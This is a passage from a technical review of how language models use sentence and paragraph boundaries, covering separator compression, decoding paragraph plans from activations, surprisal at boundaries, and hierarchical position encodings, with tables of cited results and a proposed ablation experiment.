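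Chen, Shi and colleagues conclude that each separator compresses the segment before it. The scores are consistent with this, but they don't show how much detail the separators hold. The GSM8K prompts begin with eight worked examples, and their general form may be enough once the actual problem is among the last 256 tokens. Separators also normally get a lot of attention, so removing them could disrupt the attention weights even if they held little content.

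Tests of exact recall suggest that the summaries are coarse. Chen, Shi and colleagues report that their method can usually find one sentence hidden in a long text, but in that test they let the first and last layers attend to everything, so the model could read the hidden sentence directly. Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, ran a version of the separator method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That version scored 10 on recall, while the same model with full attention scored 100.

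They also trained Llama 3.2 3B to compress sentences deliberately. They inserted special "gist" tokens after each sentence and blocked later sentences from attending to anything else in it. The recall score depended strongly on the number of gist tokens:

| Gist tokens per sentence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 30 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 63.6 | 66.6 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 70.9 |

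Using one token per sentence preserved most of the performance on HellaSwag, whose texts are short, but almost none of the ability to recall text exactly. An ordinary full stop probably holds less information than such a token because it isn't specifically trained to store a sentence's information.

In the same model, punctuation can also determine which content is compressed together. Each example in one test was a question followed by a numbered label. The labels had no full stop after them, so the model compressed each one together with the next question. Adding the full stops nearly doubled the score.

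### Do sentence boundaries limit which words a prediction depends on?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, studied the role of boundaries through predictions alone. They gave GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B 100 words of English or Chinese text and kept the last w words intact. They deleted the earlier words, shuffled them or replaced them with random ones. If the word to be predicted is d words from the start of its sentence, the loss of information is

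deficit(w, d) = JS(N, M)

where N is the model's prediction from the full text, M is its prediction from the altered text, and JS (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical.

The deficit fell as the window of intact words grew, and it dropped especially sharply where the window reached past the start of the sentence. Words in the current sentence therefore affected the prediction more than their closeness alone would explain. GPT-2 with random weights showed no such sharp drop, so the effect comes from training. The effect was about the same in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and with 1,000 words of text.

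Punctuation accounts for most of the effect. When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark before the predicted word, the effect nearly vanished. When they kept the punctuation but replaced nouns and verbs to make the sentences meaningless, the effect weakened but remained. Commas followed by words such as "and" had a clear effect in Chinese, but in English their effect was weak for Qwen2.5 and absent for GPT-2.

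The boundary effect was stronger when the earlier words were random than when they were missing, even though random words give the full stop nothing useful to summarise. This is evidence for marking. The effect was likely stronger because the full stop separates the sentence from the nonsense before it. Without a full stop, a model could treat the random words and "boats stayed behind" as one sentence.

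Human readers showed a similar but weaker effect. Liu and Ding asked 100 people to continue Chinese texts in which only the last 8 to 12 words were intact. The missing word was always ten words into its sentence, so the test covered only one distance from the boundary. People's deficit already dropped sharply with nine intact words, before the window reached the boundary, perhaps because they could infer where the sentence began.

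A separator can also direct attention to content stored elsewhere. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to look up an entry in a list. Separating the entries with newlines instead of spaces raised its attention to the correct key by 25%. *Think in Sentences* (2026) added a special delimiter after each sentence and found that it received far more attention than full stops or newlines. Attention to the separator itself is harder to interpret, because the model could be reading a summary from it or using it as an attention sink.

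### Recovering the next paragraph from a paragraph break

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tested whether a paragraph break contains information about the next paragraph. They count a model as planning a paragraph if the paragraph's content can be decoded from the activations before the model writes it, whether or not the model uses that information.

They had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write a million texts, with about ten million paragraphs in total, and worked with its activations at the double newlines between paragraphs. Llama's tokenizer merges a full stop and a double newline into one token, so the break is often also the end of a sentence. They used two decoders:

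- The continuation decoder gives a fresh copy of the model only a BOS token and a double newline. It replaces the activations at the double newline with the saved ones and lets the copy write up to 128 tokens. It needs no training.
- The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a separate network that converts a text into 1,024 numbers and back. A linear map, trained on 100,000 examples, predicts the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from what the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers add to the residual stream. SONAR then turns the predicted vector into text.

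Pochinkov and colleagues compared the decoded text with the real next paragraph by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and by BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning. They also had GPT-4o-mini score the subject and details against a rubric. As baselines, they gave the model no text at all, the first few tokens of the real paragraph, or everything that came before it. A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure:

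| Source of the text | Cosine | BLEURT | Related subject or closer | Some shared details | Details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.20 | 0.19 | 4% | – | – |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 0.36 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 | 0.40 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| First 5 tokens | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | 55% | 17% |
| First 10 tokens | – | – | 51% | – | – |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 0.62 | 99% | – | 79% |

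By most of these measures, the break holds about as much information about the next paragraph as that paragraph's first five tokens. The decoders usually recover the subject but few of the facts. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the autoencoder decoder described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The continuation decoder also wrote about a conference, but left blanks for the year, place and field.

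Some of this could be guessed without any plan, because paragraphs in one article usually share a subject, and a summary of the text so far would reveal it. The baseline with no text can't measure how well a decoder would do from such a summary. Neither can the baseline with all the preceding text, because there the model writes the next paragraph itself. A suitable control would train the same linear map on the SONAR vector of the previous paragraph, but Pochinkov and colleagues report no such test.

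In another experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having Gemma 2 9B write 20 pairs of paragraphs, with a different subject in each paragraph of a pair. They then applied the continuation decoder to tokens near the break. The similarity of the decoded text to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The break therefore held information about the second paragraph's subject, which the first paragraph didn't share. If the prompt named both subjects, as it did in their experiment on layers, the model may only have retrieved the second one from the prompt.

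The experiment on layers used two versions of a prompt for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. It combined the lower layers' activations from one version with the upper layers' from the other and tested which subject the decoder produced. Layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the most influence, and earlier layers had little. The paper doesn't name the model, but 42 layers fits Gemma 2 9B and not Llama 3.2 3B.

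To test whether the double newline itself triggers the change of subject, Pochinkov and colleagues also replaced a nearby token with one. Similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45 when the inserted break came five tokens early, compared with 0.62 at the natural position. Tokens before the break normally scored about 0.12, so an early break seems to bring some of the next subject forward. The results varied widely, and the researchers conclude that the double newline has this effect only in some cases.

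The same method recovered much less about whole documents. From the newline after the prompt, a linear map predicted an outline of the text that Llama was about to write. The outline's subject was at least related to the text's in 54% of cases, but the two shared even minimal details in only 24%. Llama's small size may be one reason. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that features representing a coming word before the model writes "a" or "an" were seldom active in the smaller Qwen3 models.

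Even when the next subject can be decoded from a break, the model may not use the information stored there, since later tokens can also attend to the prompt. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested this for rhyming couplets by replacing activations at the end of the first line and checking whether the second line's rhyme changed. In Gemma 3 27B, the newline became the effective place to intervene from about layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the newline's activations had almost no effect, and the rhyme continued to depend on the last word of the first line.

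## How much does knowing the place improve next-token prediction?

A position signal can improve a model's predictions only if the next token depends on its place in the text, and word counts show that it does. In *What should be encoded by position embedding for neural network language models?*, Yu, Zhang and Liu (2023) found that the frequency of words and word sequences in large corpora depended on their position in the sentence, whether they came at its start or end, and the sentence's length.

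It is harder to check whether the signal adds information beyond the preceding words, because a language model predicts from the whole context. Researchers start from surprisal, the loss on a single token.

### Where text is hard to predict

Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025) found in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* that surprisal drops just before a boundary and jumps just after it in texts in six languages. Their averages for German are below, where a discourse unit is the smallest stretch of text that conveys a complete proposition, often a clause.

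| Boundary | Last token before it | First token after it |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse unit | 1.30 | 6.39 |
| Sentence | 1.07 | 7.06 |
| Paragraph | 1.47 | 7.75 |

The last token of a sentence is usually its closing punctuation, so the model already predicts most sentence ends fairly well. Even perfect knowledge of where each sentence ends could lower the surprisal of these tokens by only 1.07 on average. Opening words are much harder to predict because a sentence can start in many ways. A position signal might not help with them, since the full stop already shows that a new sentence is starting.

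Tsipidi and colleagues tested whether surprisal also varies away from the boundaries by fitting waves that complete one or more cycles per sentence, paragraph or discourse unit. Their baseline already included the token's length, the surprisal of the previous token, the relative position in the document and whether a boundary was within one, two or four tokens. For English, sentence waves lowered the mean squared error from 9.91 to 9.55 (3.6%). Discourse-unit waves lowered it to 9.46 and paragraph waves to 9.73, while document waves gave no improvement. In a related study, *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) had found that features deep in the nested structure of a discourse predicted surprisal better than shallow ones.

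These percentages don't measure how much a position signal helps prediction. The waves stretch to fit the full length of each sentence, which isn't available to a next-token model until the sentence ends. The surprisal values also come from models that may already use position signals.

### Why loss falls along the context

Loss tends to fall along the context, most steeply at the start, mainly because later tokens have more text before them. The fall therefore does not by itself show that models benefit from absolute position.

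Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, proposed that a text is equally unpredictable throughout if the reader takes all the earlier text into account. Their argument splits the earlier text into the last few words (near) and everything before them (far). If X is the next word, then

H(X | near, far) = H(X | near) − I(X; far | near)

where H is entropy, the average surprisal of an ideal predictor, and I is the information that the distant text adds. This information should grow as the text gets longer. If the left side stays constant, H(X | near) must therefore rise. Genzel and Charniak could test only this last prediction, with a model limited to a few neighbouring words, and it held.

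In *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) tested the proposal directly with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which can use distant text. On English and Arabic news articles, surprisal fell sharply at the beginning. It then rose and levelled off, kept falling slowly, or rose slowly before falling again, depending on the collection. With a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, surprisal generally rose over the same articles.

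Comparing the two models helps separate the effect of position from the effect of context. The trigram model uses the same amount of context at every position, so its surprisal must rise because later words are harder to predict from their neighbours alone. Where GPT-2's surprisal fell, the more distant text more than made up for this added difficulty.

GPT-2 also has to infer what kind of text it is processing. Fine-tuning on similar articles lowered surprisal most at the beginning of the text. Adding the headline made the first words much easier to predict, but after 100 words the advantage was marginal.

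*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, measuring Gemma 3 4B's surprisal on the same paragraphs with and without the text before them. It used illustrated stories of up to 20 paragraphs in 13 languages. With the earlier paragraphs in the context, average surprisal fell over the story in every language. Without them, it showed no significant trend in nine languages and rose in the other four. The fall therefore depends on the earlier text and not on some property of later paragraphs.

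Position could still contribute a little, because the earlier paragraphs also move the tested paragraph to a later index. Putting unrelated text of the same length in front of it instead would separate the effect of position from the effect of the earlier paragraphs' content.

Earlier text also makes paragraph openings easier to predict. In English, the jump in surprisal from the last word of one paragraph to the first word of the next was 69% smaller when the model had the earlier paragraphs in its context.

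### A worked example with full stops

Suppose that grammar allows a full stop at two places, one early in a sentence and one late. The true chance of a full stop is 1% at the early place and 8% at the late one, but a model without a position signal gives it 5% at both. If p is the true chance and q is the model's estimate, the average extra loss at that place is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

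This assumes that the model divides the remaining probability correctly among the other tokens. The first term comes from full stops and the second from all other tokens:

| Place | True chance | Model's estimate | From full stops | From other tokens | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 5% | −0.016 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Late | 8% | 5% | 0.038 | −0.030 | 0.008 |

The model gives full stops too much probability early in a sentence, where they are rare, and this raises the loss on the other tokens. It gives them too little probability late in the sentence, which raises the loss on the full stops themselves.

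If the two places are equally common, not knowing which one applies raises the average loss by about 0.016 nats per token. Over a whole text the increase would be smaller, since at many places grammar is enough to rule out a full stop, with no need to count.

The effect on individual tokens is much larger. At the late place, the loss on a full stop is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats for a model that gives it 5%, compared with −ln 0.08 = 2.53 for a model with the right estimate. An average over all tokens could hide this difference. But measuring the loss only on full stops would also be misleading, because a model that gave them 8% everywhere would have a lower loss than the 5% model on every full stop but a higher loss overall (0.026 nats of extra loss instead of 0.016).

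The example is about a model with no position signal. Giving a model an explicit position index measures something different. If the last full stop is in the context, an ideal predictor can compute the distance from it and would gain nothing from the index. When an index lowers a real model's loss, the gain comes from position information the model had failed to compute or use. This gain can be much smaller than the total benefit of knowing the position.

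### Models with built-in sentence and paragraph numbers

*Segatron* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2020) modified Transformer-XL, a next-token model that encodes the distance between tokens and keeps a memory of the preceding text. It replaced the single token index with three indices: the paragraph's position in the document, the sentence's position in the paragraph and the token's position in the sentence. Each index got a third of the position vector.

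They trained models with about 151 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of 28,000 Wikipedia articles. The last column converts the perplexities into changes in loss:

| Position information | Perplexity | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer-XL | 24.35 | – |
| With paragraph position | 24.07 | −0.012 |
| With sentence position | 22.51 | −0.079 |
| With both | 22.47 | −0.080 |

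Nearly all the gain came from sentence position. Adding paragraph position as well lowered the loss by only another 0.002 nats. In a model with 257 million parameters, using both lowered perplexity from 18.3 to 17.1. The advantage grew during training, so the indices did more than speed up early training. However, these comparisons can't show how much of the gain depended on correct boundaries, since any change to the position encoding could affect the loss.

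*Two Stones Hit One Bird* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used two levels instead of three. A full stop or newline ends a segment. The model adds a vector for the token's index within its segment to the token vector, and attention uses the number of segments between two tokens. The design relies on long texts having more sentences but not longer ones. In a collection of books, most sentences had fewer than 50 tokens, even in texts of about 120,000 tokens.

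He et al. trained models with 155 million parameters on contexts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With 4,096 tokens from books, the two-level version of RoPE had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 158 for ordinary RoPE. The gap is this large mostly because ordinary RoPE works badly at lengths it was not trained on. ALiBi works better on long texts, and its two-level version lowered perplexity at 8,192 tokens from 28.59 to 25.24.

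On benchmarks with texts of normal length, the two-level models did about as well as the others. Those benchmarks might not detect a small benefit at this model size. On MMLU, for instance, where random guessing gives 25%, all the models scored between 25% and 27%.

In a more direct test of structural position, He and colleagues cut the text into segments of fixed length instead of ending them at full stops and newlines. Perplexity on books was worse, so real boundaries helped beyond the benefit of dividing the text into short pieces.

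Other designs let the model decide what to count. In contextual position encoding (CoPE), an attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, and the distance between tokens i and j is the sum of these weights:

distance(i, j) = Σ σ(q_i · k_m), for m from j to i

Here q_i is the query at token i, k_m is the key at token m, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head that gave full stops a weight near 1 and every other token a weight near 0 would measure distance in sentences.

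A simpler option is to keep RoPE but let the model learn how far each token advances the position. In a small model trained on the raw bytes of English and Chinese Wikipedia, the learned step averaged about 0.8 for lowercase letters, 1.2 for sentence-ending marks, 2.1 for newlines and 2.9 for the end of a document, which placed text on opposite sides of a boundary further apart. The training loss was almost the same as with ordinary RoPE, so a model can learn to use boundaries in its position encoding without predicting noticeably better.

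### Changing only the paragraph label

*Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) tested whether changing the paragraph number affects attention when the words stay the same. The models use a version of RoPE with separate coordinates for the paragraph, the sentence within the paragraph and the token within the sentence. Each coordinate rotates its own part of the query and key vectors, so Xiang could change the paragraph number without changing anything else in the input.

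The models had eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a context of 1,024 tokens. Xiang trained each version for 5,000 steps from three random starting points on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), OpenWebText (web pages) and Python code. Blocks of code separated by blank lines counted as paragraphs.

Xiang then gave the trained models false labels. A merge gave two real paragraphs the same number, and a split started a new number in the middle of a paragraph. To measure the effect, Xiang took the logarithm of the attention between pairs of tokens, subtracted a linear trend for their distance, and scaled the result so that 0 is the average within a paragraph and 1 is the average across a real paragraph break.

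| Text | Across a real break, before and after a merge | Across a sentence boundary within a paragraph, before and after a split |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 1 → −0.30 | about 0.2 → 1.06 |
| OpenWebText | 1 → −0.30 | about 0.2 → 1.07 |
| Python code | 1 → −2.77 | about −1.85 → 1.52 |

In prose, a false break had about the same effect as a real one, and in code a stronger one. Merging two paragraphs removed the effect of the break and moved attention past the usual level within a paragraph. Since the words were identical, the label must have caused these changes.

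The scale doesn't show whether attention rose or fell. Xiang describes merging as compressing attention and splitting as dilating it, but the paper's example of a split shows the opposite. In "This is what I love. You are the reason", giving the second sentence a new paragraph number reduced the attention from "You" to the first sentence.

A separate analysis compared only pairs of tokens at the same distance, and it also found less attention across paragraphs than within them. As a control, Xiang trained models with random paragraph labels, which had the same density of breaks as the real text and changed at every training step. The table gives the largest fitted drop in log attention:

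| Text | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| OpenWebText | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Python code | −0.77 | −0.24 |

A value of −0.48 means about 38% less attention. Random labels also reduced attention, so a drop alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything about paragraphs. True labels reduced attention more than random ones did in WikiText-2 and code, but in OpenWebText the difference was within the margin of error.

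In all three collections, attention across paragraphs also fell less when neighbouring paragraphs were similar in meaning, after accounting for length, variety of words and position.

### Does the paragraph label lower the loss?

To test whether predictions depend on the label, Xiang replaced the true labels in the trained models and measured the loss. Periodic replacements changed at regular intervals, random ones changed at random places, and constant ones put the whole text in one paragraph.

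| Labels given to the trained model | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5.411 | 5.622 | 2.383 |
| Periodic | 5.479 | 5.683 | 2.480 |
| Random | 5.562 | 5.720 | 2.641 |
| Constant | 5.758 | 5.922 | 2.720 |

The order was the same in all nine comparisons, one for each combination of starting point and text collection. The trained models therefore rely on the label's content, not just its presence. But this doesn't show that the label lowered their loss, because a model trained with a reliable label will make worse predictions when the label becomes false, even if it could have done just as well without one.

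Xiang also tested the reverse, giving true labels to a model trained on periodic ones, and the model's loss rose by 0.015 to 0.040 nats. True labels helped only models that had learned to use them.

To measure what a label contributes, one has to compare models trained with and without it. Xiang did this too:

| Coordinates during training | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
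| Ordinary RoPE | 5.383 | 5.593 | 2.385 |
| Sentence and token only | 5.480 | 5.718 | 2.504 |
| Sentence, token and true paragraph | 5.411 | 5.622 | 2.383 |
| Sentence, token and random paragraph | 5.437 | 5.669 | 2.507 |

The models with true paragraph labels did worse than models with ordinary RoPE on both prose collections, by about 0.03 nats. On code, the difference of 0.002 nats was smaller than the variation between training runs. The models relied on their paragraph labels, but the labels did not make them better than ordinary models.

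The table also shows that testing a trained model with false labels can overstate the value of true ones. On WikiText-2, switching a trained model from true to random labels raised its loss by 0.151 nats. A model trained with random labels from the start was only 0.026 nats worse than one trained with true labels, probably because it had learned not to depend on the labels. The first difference is nearly six times the second on WikiText-2 and about twice the second on the other two collections.

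Constant labels gave the worst results, but they remove the order of the paragraphs as well as the breaks between them. Xiang's three-coordinate models have no running token index. If every paragraph has the same number, the fifth token of the second sentence has the same coordinates in each one, so the encoding no longer shows which paragraph came first. The model with only sentence and token coordinates has the same problem, which probably explains why it did worse than ordinary RoPE. True paragraph labels therefore help partly by restoring the order that ordinary RoPE already provides.

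Segatron's coordinates are very similar to Xiang's, yet they lowered the loss by 0.08 nats. The two studies differ in their data, the encoding they replaced and the length of training (200,000 steps for Segatron's base model, 5,000 for Xiang's). Context length could also matter, since each layer of Segatron's base model could attend to about 300 tokens and so had few paragraphs to keep in order. No experiment isolates the reason for the different results, and all of these models are small.

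Neither study shows whether ordinary models use paragraph signals that they develop themselves. Xiang's ordinary RoPE models contained only weak information about paragraphs at the last layer. A linear probe there predicted whether a token and the one before it belonged to the same paragraph with a balanced accuracy of 61% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%.

### How to measure the benefit in an ordinary model

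An ordinary model receives no paragraph label that an experiment could falsify, so the experiment has to change the signals inside the model's activations. The directions in Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the last full stop or newline are good candidates. The experiment should target the whole subspace in which the average activation varies with that distance, rather than a single latent.

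The researcher would then replace each token's component in that subspace with the average over all distances. This removes the information about distance but keeps the activations close to their usual range. The researcher would measure the change in loss separately for full stops, newlines, the opening words of sentences and paragraphs, and all other tokens. The controls would be to remove random directions with the same variance and, separately, dense directions that don't track position.

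In the full-stop example, a model without the distance should give full stops too much probability early in a sentence and too little late in it. Its loss should therefore rise on other tokens near the start and on full stops near the end. If the loss rises by a similar amount everywhere, the intervention has probably just damaged the model. Removing the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku had this kind of selective effect, raising the loss mainly on newlines.

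The ends of sentences are the most informative places to measure the effect of paragraph position, because there the model predicts whether the paragraph continues or a new one begins. The measurement would have to include tokens that merge a full stop with the newlines after it.

The model doesn't need to count to predict an opening word, because the boundary token has just appeared. If removing the directions raises the loss on opening words, the directions probably also carry a start marker or information about content.

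A second version of the experiment would insert a false distance instead of removing the true one. If the model uses distance as expected, giving a token four places into a sentence the average component for the twenty-fifth place should make a full stop more likely. That increase would be harder to explain as general damage to the model.

Even if neither intervention has an effect, the model may still use sentence position, because later layers can attend to the full stop again and recompute the distance. The researcher would therefore have to intervene at several layers in a row.

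A positive result would have the same limitation as Xiang's false labels. It would show how much the trained model relies on the position signal, but a model without the signal might predict almost as well by using grammar. To better estimate the signal's benefit, the researcher could keep the directions removed while training the model further, give an unmodified copy the same amount of extra training, and then compare their losses.
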